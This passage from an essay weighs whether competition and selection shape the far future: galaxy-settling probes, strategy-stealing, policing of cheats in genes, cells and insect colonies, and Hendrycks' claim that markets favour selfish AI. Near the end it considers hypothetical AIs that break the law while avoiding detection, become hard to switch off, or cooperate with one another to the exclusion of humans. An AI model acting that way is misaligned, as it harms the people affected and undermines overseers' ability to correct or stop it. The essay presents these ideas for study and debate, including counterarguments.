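In an endless universe, even a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal. After travelling a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and would have surrounded their rivals.

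The real race can't go on that long, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow. Even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can never affect 95 percent of the galaxies we can now see. That leaves about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars in total, which is far too few for the Locusts' tiny advantage to matter.

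The settlers would also burn fewer resources because the race eventually ends. Early on, the Eudaimonians would be wasteful in some of the same ways as the Locusts, such as taking a solar system apart to launch faster probes, because reaching more galaxies would allow more happy lives. Shulman argues that the benefit of this shrinks as the universe fills up. Eudaimonians at the very edge would have nowhere left to send probes, so they would have no reason to burn anything. Much of the territory would be close to that edge, since half of a sphere's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

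The plan also needs the instructions to survive the journey intact. Animals pass on mutations, but a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and compare them. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote will give the wrong result there only about three times in a trillion.

Comparing copies protects the wording of a goal, but an AI that keeps learning might start to interpret the same words differently. For AIs that enforce a constitution, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests storing the original AI in several places and reloading it from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals. This should work for probes too.

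### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg give a different reason to doubt that Locusts would take over. They argue that a civilisation could skip nearly all the short hops in Hanson's model and send probes from one star system straight to every galaxy within reach.

In their plan, robots first mine Mercury and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun and collect its light. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of mirrors powers more mining, so the work speeds up, and the robots take the planet apart in about 31 years, removing most of it in the last four. The mirrors then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns. Because the launchers provide the speed, a probe needs fuel only for braking. Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this machine could weigh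 as little as 30 grams, though they also consider a 500-tonne version.

| Rocket for braking | Launch speed | Bright galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed, 30 g machine | Sunlight needed, 500 t machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

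The last two columns show how long the mirrors would have to collect sunlight to power all the launches. The totals allow for losses on the way by sending two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99*c*. Each arriving machine builds its own mirrors and launches probes to the stars around it, so settlers could reach nearly every star in two or three generations.

That gives selection almost no time to work. A type with a 1 percent advantage per generation improves its odds by only about 3 percent in three generations. Crossing 10 billion light years in hops of 100 light years would instead take 100 million generations, and an advantage of one in a million per generation would then be overwhelming. Armstrong and Sandberg make this argument directly against Hanson. They expect that settlers who spread in a few large steps would have no tendency to waste resources and would be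 easier for their founders to control.

The plan is most vulnerable to dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out at 0.99*c* for one to reach the farthest galaxies. This number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust as they assume would raise it to about 700 trillion. They admit that it would then be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. Settlers might have to return to shorter hops, which would restore the many generations that Hanson's argument needs.

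### Whether selection favours patience

Shulman's argument is a special case of a broader one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that "what natural selection selects for is patience" rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking over, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Patient investors end up with most of the money, and people who care what government will look like in a century use their influence to shape it rather than to win today.

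This answers part of Bostrom's worry about agents who spend resources on enjoying life. They fall behind because they spend resources along the way, so they could keep up by saving everything and enjoying it later. But someone has to forgo that enjoyment in the meantime, possibly for billions of years. Christiano accepts that people's preferences about their own lives will eventually have nearly no influence, which many people would consider a serious loss.

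Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look much like a contest of patience. Animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them direct urges to eat and breed. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Parents have children who disagree with them, and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring staff, whose values gradually change what it does. He expects both obstacles to disappear once people can build machines that plan ahead and have the values their makers choose.

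He is also fairly optimistic about the values that patience would preserve. When people think about the distant future, they tend to say generous things, and few want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guesses that a future based on everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse by his own standards than one based on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He acknowledges that this impression comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. Whether the optimism is justified affects what people should work on now. In a critique of Christiano's argument, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) points out that if the future won't be good by default, preventing suffering on a vast scale becomes more important relative to ensuring humanity's survival.

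The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that Christiano was assuming people would build machines with stable goals before much more evolution took place, give them altruistic values, and make them efficient enough to survive against cruder competitors. Christiano thought this more likely than not, but put the chance below 90 percent.

### When copying a rival doesn't work

Six years later, Christiano named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can later use it for whatever they want. If humans hold 99 percent of the world's resources and the AI holds 1 percent, the humans can divide into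 99 groups of the AI's size. If each group does as well as the AI, the humans keep 99 percent.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is exactly true. He discusses several ways it could fail:

- Engineers may find it easier to build AIs that pursue goals anyone can check, such as profit, than AIs that pursue something as vague as a good life. The same goes for institutions.
- Agents with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
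- Some groups need living humans to decide what their resources are for, and humans are fragile.
- Some values may be easier to argue for than others, so a rival could talk people out of theirs.
- A rival can gain concessions by threatening to destroy what others care about.
- People want things in the near term too, and what they spend on those they can't invest in the future.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano adds that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Dai adds that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

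Copying can fail even between two agents who plan perfectly. Suppose A values its own victory at 3 and B's victory at 2, because it would find that result acceptable. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value mutual destruction at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attack has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both sides. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if B waits too, each side has an even chance of winning.

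B would attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and waiting only 1.5. Knowing this, A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from attacking first and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, although it has the same weapons as B and the first move. Being able to tolerate a rival's victory is a weakness here. The Eudaimonians wouldn't have this weakness against the Locusts, because a Locust victory would be worth next to nothing to them.

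Locusts also pose a problem because they value expansion for its own sake and so have little reason to agree not to burn galaxies. Two groups that both wanted to use the galaxies for something could make that deal. If burning a galaxy made the next probe 1 percent faster, Locusts would do it every time, and the Eudaimonians would have to choose between wasting the galaxy and losing the race. Shulman's argument therefore requires both that the instructions take few resources and that burning resources brings only small gains in speed, or stops bringing them early enough to leave plenty behind.

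### Whether the settlers would ever stop racing

Hanson replied to Shulman that patient settlers could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if they controlled much of the frontier at the start, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That seems right, though the probe's designers would still have to want it to have self-control.

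In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that selection will eventually give our descendants a simple, abstract desire for more descendants. Until the race ends, settlers with that desire would act just like patient Eudaimonians, so selection would neither favour nor remove them. Assadi suggests that goals with no current use could disappear the way whales' feet did.

Whether the Eudaimonians' purpose survives would then depend on how accurately they copy it and how many times. Suppose one colony in a million loses its purpose in each generation and never recovers it. After 100 million generations, almost no colonies would still have it. At a rate of one in a trillion, 99.99 percent would. With only three generations, even a rate of one in a hundred would leave 97 percent of colonies with their purpose. Armstrong and Sandberg's large jumps would therefore protect the settlers from accidental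 drift as well as from selection.

Another critic asked whether settlers could ever stop preparing for war. If colonies are hard to defend, each may have to devote all its resources to weapons, even after there is nothing left to settle. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help defenders. At worst, he said, settlers could use their resources quickly, before anyone took them. But this could waste much of the resources' value if they are worth far more when used later, as Sandberg suggests.

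The same critic doubted that anyone would pay to send happiness to distant galaxies, since the builders would get nothing back. Shulman replied that the first launches would need a huge mobilisation of resources, and that few people would rally behind a plan to spread Locusts. But if six hours of sunlight is enough, a launch wouldn't need many supporters. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that as civilisation's energy supply grows, small groups will come close to being able to launch on their own. They mention religious groups, space enthusiasts and people trying to escape a dominant power, but a small group of Locusts could do the same.

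### Who launches first

Under Shulman's argument, settlers can keep the purpose they start with, but that purpose may not be a good one. In his scenario, the Eudaimonians also launch at about the same time as the Locusts, from a different place. If both groups started from the same star, neither would be closer to any of the galaxies. A head start of a week would outweigh the Locusts' four-day advantage over 10 billion light years. If a group spent a year debating its values, an equally fast rival could reach every galaxy first, although such a small lead might not be enough to secure a galaxy.

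If colonies are easy to defend, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Forethought notes that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a carefully designed system for sharing out the stars could contain mistakes that last just as long.

Groups that haven't settled on their values could launch probes first and decide later. Shulman suggests that a probe could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after it, and Forethought describes spacecraft that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive such orders. This would give people at home more time to think, but it would also give great power to whoever controlled the transmitter. By Olson's calculation, most of the territory could never send a reply, so the sender would give most orders without knowing what the probes had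 found on arrival.

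## How genes, cells and insects suppress competition within their groups

A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, nearly all of which will die with it. Their distant ancestors lived alone and competed for food. A cell that stopped working for the rest of the body and just multiplied would outgrow its neighbours, yet most bodies survive for decades. Evolution has suppressed this sort of competition within groups several times, so perhaps competition doesn't always have to end in a multipolar trap.

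In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995 with a list of eight transitions. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the list mixed such events with changes in how life stores and passes on information. For example, it included human language, although people who speak still reproduce separately. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* gives Szathmáry's revised list from 2015, which has seven transitions and still ends with language.

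Each merger gave its parts new ways to gain at the expense of the whole. Biologists call this cheating, although genes and cells have no intentions. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reviews the main conflicts and what limits them.

| Larger unit | Parts that joined | How a part can cheat | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Genes | A gene inserts extra copies of itself | Other genes silence it |
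| Complex cell | A host microbe and the bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply its energy | Mitochondria multiply at the cell's expense | Offspring get mitochondria from only one parent |
| Sexual organism | Genes from two parents | A gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm | A fair lottery between the two copies |
| Animal or plant | Cells | A cell divides without limit | Growth from a single cell, and defences against tumours |
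| Insect colony | Insects | A worker lays eggs of her own | Other workers eat them |

### Selection between groups and within them

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the advantage cheats have inside their groups from the harm they do to those groups. Let *p* be the share of cheats in the whole population, *p*ᵢ their share in group *i*, and *w*ᵢ the average number of offspring per member of that group. If *w̄* is the average number of offspring across the population and all groups start out the same size, then:

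*w̄* × Δ*p* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + average of (*w*ᵢ × Δ*p*ᵢ)

Here Δ means the change over one generation. The first term measures selection between groups, and its covariance, Cov, is negative if groups with more cheats have fewer offspring. The second term measures selection within groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 100. Group A has 20 cheats and group B has 80, and the rest are cooperators. Cooperators help everyone in their group, so members of A do much better than members of B. Cooperators leave 3 offspring each in A and 1 in B, and in both groups a cheat leaves half an offspring more than a cooperator.

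| | Cooperators | Cheats | Cooperators' offspring | Cheats' offspring | Share of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 240 | 70 | 20% → 22.6% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 80% → 85.7% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 260 | 190 | 50% → 42.2% |

The cheats' share rises within both groups but falls overall, because group A grows so much more. In the equation, the between-group term is −0.255 and the within-group term is +0.08. Their sum is −0.175, which divided by the average of 2.25 offspring gives a fall of 7.8 percentage points.

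The cooperators' success won't last if the same groups persist. Even if the cheats' relative advantage in group A never increased, cheats would make up over 80 percent of the group after 20 generations. Cooperation can last if new groups keep forming and differ enough from one another, or if something reduces what a cheat gains within its group.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a laboratory version of this contest. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The green strain grew slightly faster. Every two days the researchers discarded half of the wells and started two new wells from each of the rest, using about 100 cells per well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they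 kept the wells closest to an even mixture, red survived, even though it still grew more slowly than green in every well. Selection between groups can therefore outweigh a steady disadvantage within them, although in this experiment the researchers imposed that selection themselves.

### A fair lottery for genes

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, puts one of the two into each egg or sperm. Each copy normally has a 50 percent chance of being included. When the odds are equal, a gene spreads most by helping the whole body reproduce, which also benefits the body's other genes.

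Some genes get around this through what biologists call meiotic drive. In fruit flies, a stretch of DNA called *Segregation Distorter* disables sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy passes it to 95 percent or more of his offspring. A female with one copy passes it to the usual 50 percent, so the average across the two sexes is about 72.5 percent. At that rate it would spread when rare even if carriers had 30 percent fewer offspring, since 2 × 0.725 × 0.7 is slightly more than 1.

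A cheating gene can destroy an entire population. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues reported building one for malaria mosquitoes. It copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, and females with two copies are sterile. The researchers released it into two caged populations, where it initially made up 12.5 percent of the copies of that gene. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried it, and the populations collapsed because females laid too few eggs.

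Such collapses are rare in nature, partly because other genes evolve to suppress the driver. When a driver reduces the body's fertility, genes elsewhere in the genome are passed on less often, so a mutation in one of them that disables the driver tends to spread. An earlier drive from the same research group, aimed at a different gene, spread at first but then declined over 25 generations as mutations that it couldn't cut took over. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which thousands of genes share an interest in stopping the few that profit at the others' expense, so no master gene has to enforce the rule.

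The other genes in a genome don't always suppress selfish sequences. Nearly half of human DNA descends from sequences that spread by copying themselves around the genome. Most of these copies are now inactive, but they remain in nearly every cell.

### Starting again from one cell

Almost every animal starts life as a single fertilised egg, which increases the differences between groups of cells. Suppose one percent of the cells in a species' bodies are cheats, and each new body grows from one cell chosen at random. Then 99 percent of new bodies contain no cheats, and the rest consist entirely of cheats, with no cooperators to exploit. If each new body grew from 100 random cells instead, about 63 percent would contain at least one cheat, and nearly all of those cheats would have cooperators to exploit. With random founders, the fraction of the variation that lies between groups is one divided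 by the number of founding cells, so selection between groups is strongest when each group starts from a single cell.

Slime moulds show what can happen without this bottleneck. These amoebas live alone until food runs short, when thousands gather into a slug that crawls towards light and heat. As Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *The philosophy of social evolution* explains, about a fifth then die to form a stalk, and the others turn into spores at the top. An amoeba that avoids the stalk gains at the others' expense. Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) mixed the amoebas thoroughly before each of 31 rounds of growth, so that those in a slug were hardly related. This favoured mutants that cheated when mixed with other amoebas, including some that could no longer build a fruiting body by themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers measured how often such mutants arise and found that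 they would be too rare to spread if each group grew from a single cell.

Yeast can evolve such a bottleneck quickly. William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled yeast, let the tubes stand briefly each day, and started the next day's culture with only what had sunk to the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, all ten populations consisted mainly of snowflake-shaped clusters, whose cells had stopped separating after they divided. A snowflake reproduces when a branch breaks off, and all the cells on that branch descend from the one at its base, which makes it hard for cheats to get into a new cluster.

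The clusters also evolved as wholes. Rainey notes that genes that make single yeast cells die came to help the branches break, which is how a snowflake cluster reproduces. Bozdag and colleagues reported in 2023 that after 600 days, clusters in populations growing without oxygen were about 20,000 times their original size, large enough to see with the naked eye.

These experiments show that the first steps towards a larger unit can be easy, but the researchers imposed the selection between clusters by throwing away whatever didn't sink. The snowflake clusters are also much simpler than an animal with organs.

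### Workers that eat one another's eggs

In bees, ants and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males. A worker who has never mated can therefore still have sons, and she is more closely related to them than to the queen's sons. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers who could cheat by laying their own eggs.

Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 how honeybees prevent this. They put male eggs laid by queens and by workers into colonies that had a queen. Within a day the bees removed nearly all the workers' eggs but only around half of the queens'. Visscher later estimated that workers lay about 7 percent of the male eggs in a colony but are the mothers of only about one in a thousand adult males. On those figures, a worker's egg is roughly 75 times less likely than a queen's to produce an adult.

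One explanation depends on how closely the bees are related. A worker shares a quarter of her genes, in the sense that matters here, with the queen's son, who is her brother. She shares three eighths with the son of a full sister but only one eighth with the son of a half-sister. If the queen has mated with *k* males in equal measure, the average worker's relatedness to another worker's son is:

1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

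This equals a quarter when *k* is 2. Honeybee queens usually mate with about a dozen males, which lowers the average to about 0.15, so workers do better by raising the queen's sons than their sisters' sons. Each worker would do better still by having her own sons, with a relatedness of a half, but her sisters benefit from stopping her.

Policing can also benefit a colony because egg-laying workers do less work. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* compared 50 species and found that relatedness did not predict in which ones the workers left male production to the queen. A summary published alongside it, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), interprets this as evidence that workers police to keep the colony efficient. Two years later, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks analysed 90 species and found that workers did police more often where relatedness favoured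 it. The two explanations are compatible, and neither fits every case. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers destroy worker-laid eggs in large colonies but not in new ones, although their relatedness is the same. Workers of this species hardly ever lay eggs when there is a healthy queen, so *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that they may simply be destroying any egg that smells unfamiliar.

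Policing also deters cheating. In another study from 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. More workers abstained in species where they were less closely related, which is the opposite of what relatedness alone would predict. Workers seem to hold back mostly because policing would stop their cheating from succeeding.

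The queen of the common wasp helps workers police one another by marking her eggs with chemicals that let workers tell them from other eggs (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*). She doesn't have to catch the workers that lay eggs, since any worker that finds an unmarked egg can eat it. The fishers of Alanya policed one another in much the same way.

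### Cells that go back to competing

In cancer, the cells of a body start competing again. A cell acquires a mutation that makes it divide more, its descendants acquire more mutations, and selection favours those that multiply fastest. The single-cell bottleneck removes only cheats that existed before the body began to grow, so a large, long-lived animal also needs ways to deal with those that arise later.

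Mutant cells compete successfully even in healthy people. Martincorena and colleagues (2018) examined the gullet lining of nine people who had no cancer there. In the middle-aged and older people, cells with mutations in a single gene, *NOTCH1*, covered 12 to 80 percent of the tissue. Most such growths never become tumours. Bodies usually survive these differences between cells because they stop the most dangerous kinds of growth.

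Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 5 percent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people, even though elephants have far more cells in which a cancer could start. Elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or kill themselves, while humans have one. Presumably, large animals with weaker defences left fewer descendants, which is again selection between groups, with each animal as a group of cells.

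A cancer usually dies with its host, but some cancers spread from one animal to another. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. The cells in these tumours descend from a different animal than the one they are growing in, and they have continued to evolve long after that original animal died. Similarly, in South Africa, a line of honeybee workers that can produce daughters without mating has been invading other bees' colonies since about 1990. These workers do little work and lay eggs that escape policing, and the colonies die.

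### What changes when there is only one group

The biological cases give some grounds for hope, because complex life survived even though cheats had an advantage in each case and no ruler checked every gene, cell or worker. Since policing also discourages attempts to cheat, a society with reliable enforcement might rarely have to punish. Similar deterrence could support the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton.

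But in all these cases, groups were competing with other groups. Genomes that failed to control driving genes and bodies that failed to control tumours died out, and better-defended rivals took their place. A singleton with no rivals would be the only group in the population, so the covariance in Price's equation would be zero and only selection within the group would be left. If the singleton's enforcement slowly weakened, no better-policed rival would replace it.

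Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, make a similar argument about protecting the global environment. They think cultural groups have evolved to cooperate internally because they compete with one another. For example, fierce competition between gangs of lobster fishers seems to have made each gang more cooperative. To evolve rules for managing a whole planet in the same way, humanity would need many planet-wide societies, each with its own planet. Instead, societies compete for the resources of a single planet, which favours those that extract the most. They also warn that further competition could make societies more united internally and more dangerous to one another.

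The figures in their article show that selection between countries is weak. There are only about 200 countries, which last an estimated 250 years each, compared with some 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. Companies should therefore adapt much faster, and because they don't control a territory, they are under pressure to acquire resources regardless of the damage elsewhere.

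This argument is a strong reason to doubt that a peaceful world order will evolve by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could design one. Waring and colleagues admit that their models leave out foresight, and they point out that countries have already made global agreements, such as the one that protects the ozone layer. These agreements require far less unity than a beehive. A single authority could also create some variation on purpose, by letting provinces try different rules and copying those that worked. Like the researchers who chose among wells of bacteria, it would have to choose its own criterion for success. Keeping an institution honest for millions of years may be harder than founding it, and the biological record has no example of cooperation lasting that long without competition from outside.

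Bostrom's warning about judging evolution by its successes applies here too. Bourke points out that if internal conflict destroyed a lineage soon after a transition, we wouldn't find it among living species. Many transitions could therefore have failed for each one that produced something like a beehive, and a planet with one civilisation may get only one attempt.

There is no precedent for a group that includes everybody, either. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism since the beginning of life has contained all life. Assadi observes that the largest organisms and states have grown over time, and that one could extrapolate this trend to a world government. But in every transition we know of, the new, larger units went on to compete with one another, as wolves do even though the cells inside each wolf cooperate.

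### What the parts gave up

The parts of these larger units also lost most of their independence. The bacteria that became mitochondria once had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria keep only 37. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, calls this a "complexity drain". A single-celled organism needs many internal parts to find food, move and defend itself, whereas a skin cell mostly has to stay attached to its neighbours. Some cells that carry sugar through plants have hardly any internal parts left and rely on neighbouring cells. The workers of some social insects have no ovaries.

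Competition inside the group stopped, but selection on the group then removed whatever the parts no longer needed. If the same thing happened to people, they might be safe from one another and still suffer value erosion, losing the things that made their lives worth protecting. A human government wouldn't have to treat its citizens this way, since it could aim directly at their welfare. The biological cases give little reason to think such an aim would arise without somebody choosing it.

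Biologists also dispute whether policing came first. Jacobus Boomsma argues that transitions began with partners committed to each other for life, so there was little conflict to resolve. If a queen mates only once, her daughters are as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own offspring, with an average relatedness of a half in both cases. A daughter then gains by staying to help if this produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. Bourke agrees that the first multicellular bodies had no conflict, because their cells were clones. He disagrees about insects, because a daughter might also mate and replace her mother, against the interests of both her mother and her sisters.

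On either account, close relatives already shared many interests before strict policing appeared. Rival states and firms don't start with that overlap. Unrelated partners can also join, as the merger that produced the complex cell shows, but those partners did so only after they came to depend on reproducing together.

### Whether human societies are becoming organisms

Some scientists think humans have already gone through such a transition. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* argues that our ancestors suppressed competition within their groups so well that selection between groups took over. In most other primates, strong competition within groups limits cooperation. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, considers whether society is still becoming a new individual above the level of the person. Societies have grown, people specialise more, and hardly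 anybody could now live without the work of strangers.

McShea is doubtful for four reasons. People belong to overlapping families, firms, clubs and faiths, so it is hard to say where one social unit ends. Their specialisation is mostly reversible, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. There is little sign that humans have lost parts as cells in a body did. Societies also seldom reproduce. They mostly grow or persist, as a stand of aspen does, and he thinks selection for growth and persistence is too slow to produce complex adaptations. It would be slowest for a single society that simply persisted, because it could try only one set of changes at a time.

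Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers the last objection decisive. Natural selection can build a new kind of individual only if those individuals form a population and have offspring that resemble them. An empire that absorbs another grows without reproducing. Supporters could drop the requirement that societies reproduce, but then the theory would no longer explain how a beehive or a body acquired its adaptations. Conquest and imitation can still change societies a great deal, so this objection doesn't rule out value erosion by other routes.

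If the sceptics are right, people may also have less reason to fear losing their independence as mitochondria did. Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more and more as a transition proceeds. Nejad Kourki replies with evidence collected by David Graeber and David Wengrow that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were complex without that degree of control from above.

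### Humans and AI as a single unit

Rainey also doubts that human societies will merge into superorganisms, because he thinks individuals would have too much to gain by breaking the rules unless an outside power enforced them harshly. But he believes people and AI could form a new unit much more easily. His example is a law requiring every child to be given a device loaded with what the parents' devices have learned. Families would then pass on a combination of genes and software. If some combinations led people to have more children, those would spread, and selection could gradually make people and AI more dependent on each other.

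The mechanism is sound, but it would be slow if it depended on human births, because a small advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread. The software would also have to be passed down within families, but today millions of people can receive the same update overnight, which would erase the inherited differences between families that selection requires. Rainey relies on an enforced rule of inheritance to prevent this.

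In his 2026 article, Rainey distinguishes three ways that people and AI could become linked. AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves, then become partners of humans, much as bacteria became partners of a host cell. They might pass from parent to child, as in the example of the devices. Or a lasting AI system might manage human affairs without reproducing. He concludes that this last arrangement would not be a new evolutionary individual, because humans and AI would not reproduce as a unit, though the system could still change which people and practices succeed. A superintelligent guardian would probably be a system of this third kind, more like the researchers choosing among wells of bacteria than like an organism.

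If humans and AI did truly merge, humans might not end up in charge. In the complex cell, one partner's genes came to control the whole, and the other partner came to supply its energy. Rainey warns that having created AI would not protect us, since selection on the combined unit would favour whichever part coordinated it best. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a unit that evolved as one would need further organisation before it counted as a single mind. So humans could become parts of something that reproduces as a whole but has no mind of its own to enjoy the result.

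*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a 2025 article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg as saying that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. All of this is speculative, and no one has yet observed a human–AI unit that reproduces. But Rainey's 2026 article suggests an answer to McShea's objection that organisations rarely have offspring. If a company stored its routines and its training and decision-making methods in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent much more closely than a new firm today resembles its founder's old employer. Market competition could then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions.

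## Whether market competition selects for selfish AI systems

Selection can act on AI systems even if the companies using them never copy themselves. Whenever a firm drops one model for another, one design spreads and a rival design loses ground. As Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), this process could fill the economy with systems that gain influence at people's expense, even if nobody sets out to build one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and his argument runs as follows:

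1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the first premise, he argues that AI development meets three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. The first is variation, which will arise because armies, companies and individuals want different systems for different jobs. The second is that new systems resemble earlier ones, which they do because developers reuse code, data and training methods. (This doesn't require reproduction. Browsers have no offspring, but Microsoft's Edge runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread into a rival product.) The third is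 that some designs spread more widely than others, which happens in any market.

These conditions are easy to meet, and even products like shoes and spreadsheets meet them. It is harder to determine whether selection would be strong enough to override developers' intentions.

Hendrycks thinks market competition would select for selfish AI systems, because scruples limit what a system can do. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. Similarly, if a firm can easily switch off one system but relies on another for so much daily work that stopping it would be a nuisance, the second will tend to last longer, whether or not it has anything like a wish to survive.

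He also thinks competition has already led developers to give up some control. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Modern systems learn from data, perform far better and are much harder to inspect. This is good evidence that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems gain by making anyone else worse off.

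### What "selfish" means, and why kinship would not help

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require malice. For example, the lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. By this definition, a program that takes over somebody's job is often selfish, even if it is honest and does exactly what its owner asked.

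This definition makes the conclusion easier to reach and less alarming. Hendrycks says selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", but the program that took the job may spread because it cooperates so well with its owner. Nearly every AI system could be selfish in his sense without any of them lying or resisting control. A more alarming conclusion requires deceit and power-seeking to spread better than honest usefulness. Whether they do depends on who chooses the systems and how well the choosers can judge them.

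Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, so it might produce some between AIs and people. Hendrycks considers the usual mechanisms behind cooperation and thinks they would leave humans out.

A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the loss to the helper. By this rule, kinship would make AIs favour one another, because two copies of an AI may be identical. An AI and a human share almost nothing (Hendrycks remarks that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs), so even a huge benefit to the human wouldn't justify a small loss to the AI.

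Reciprocity, or trading favours, works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for us. Highly capable AIs might trade favours among themselves and find that humans had nothing they wanted.

Cooperative groups can outcompete divided ones, as the biological cases showed. But if humans add nothing, groups made up only of AIs will do better than mixed groups of humans and AIs.

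He doesn't expect intelligence to make AIs kind either. For intelligence to protect us, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them. All three are possible, but that is a lot to rely on.

Most of these arguments apply to a time when AI no longer needs people. For now, people decide which systems to build, pay for and copy.

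### Breeding instead of wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like animal breeding than life in the wild. They use a framework from another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. When people direct a process towards a goal, it becomes less Darwinian, even though it still meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, so it isn't clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI.

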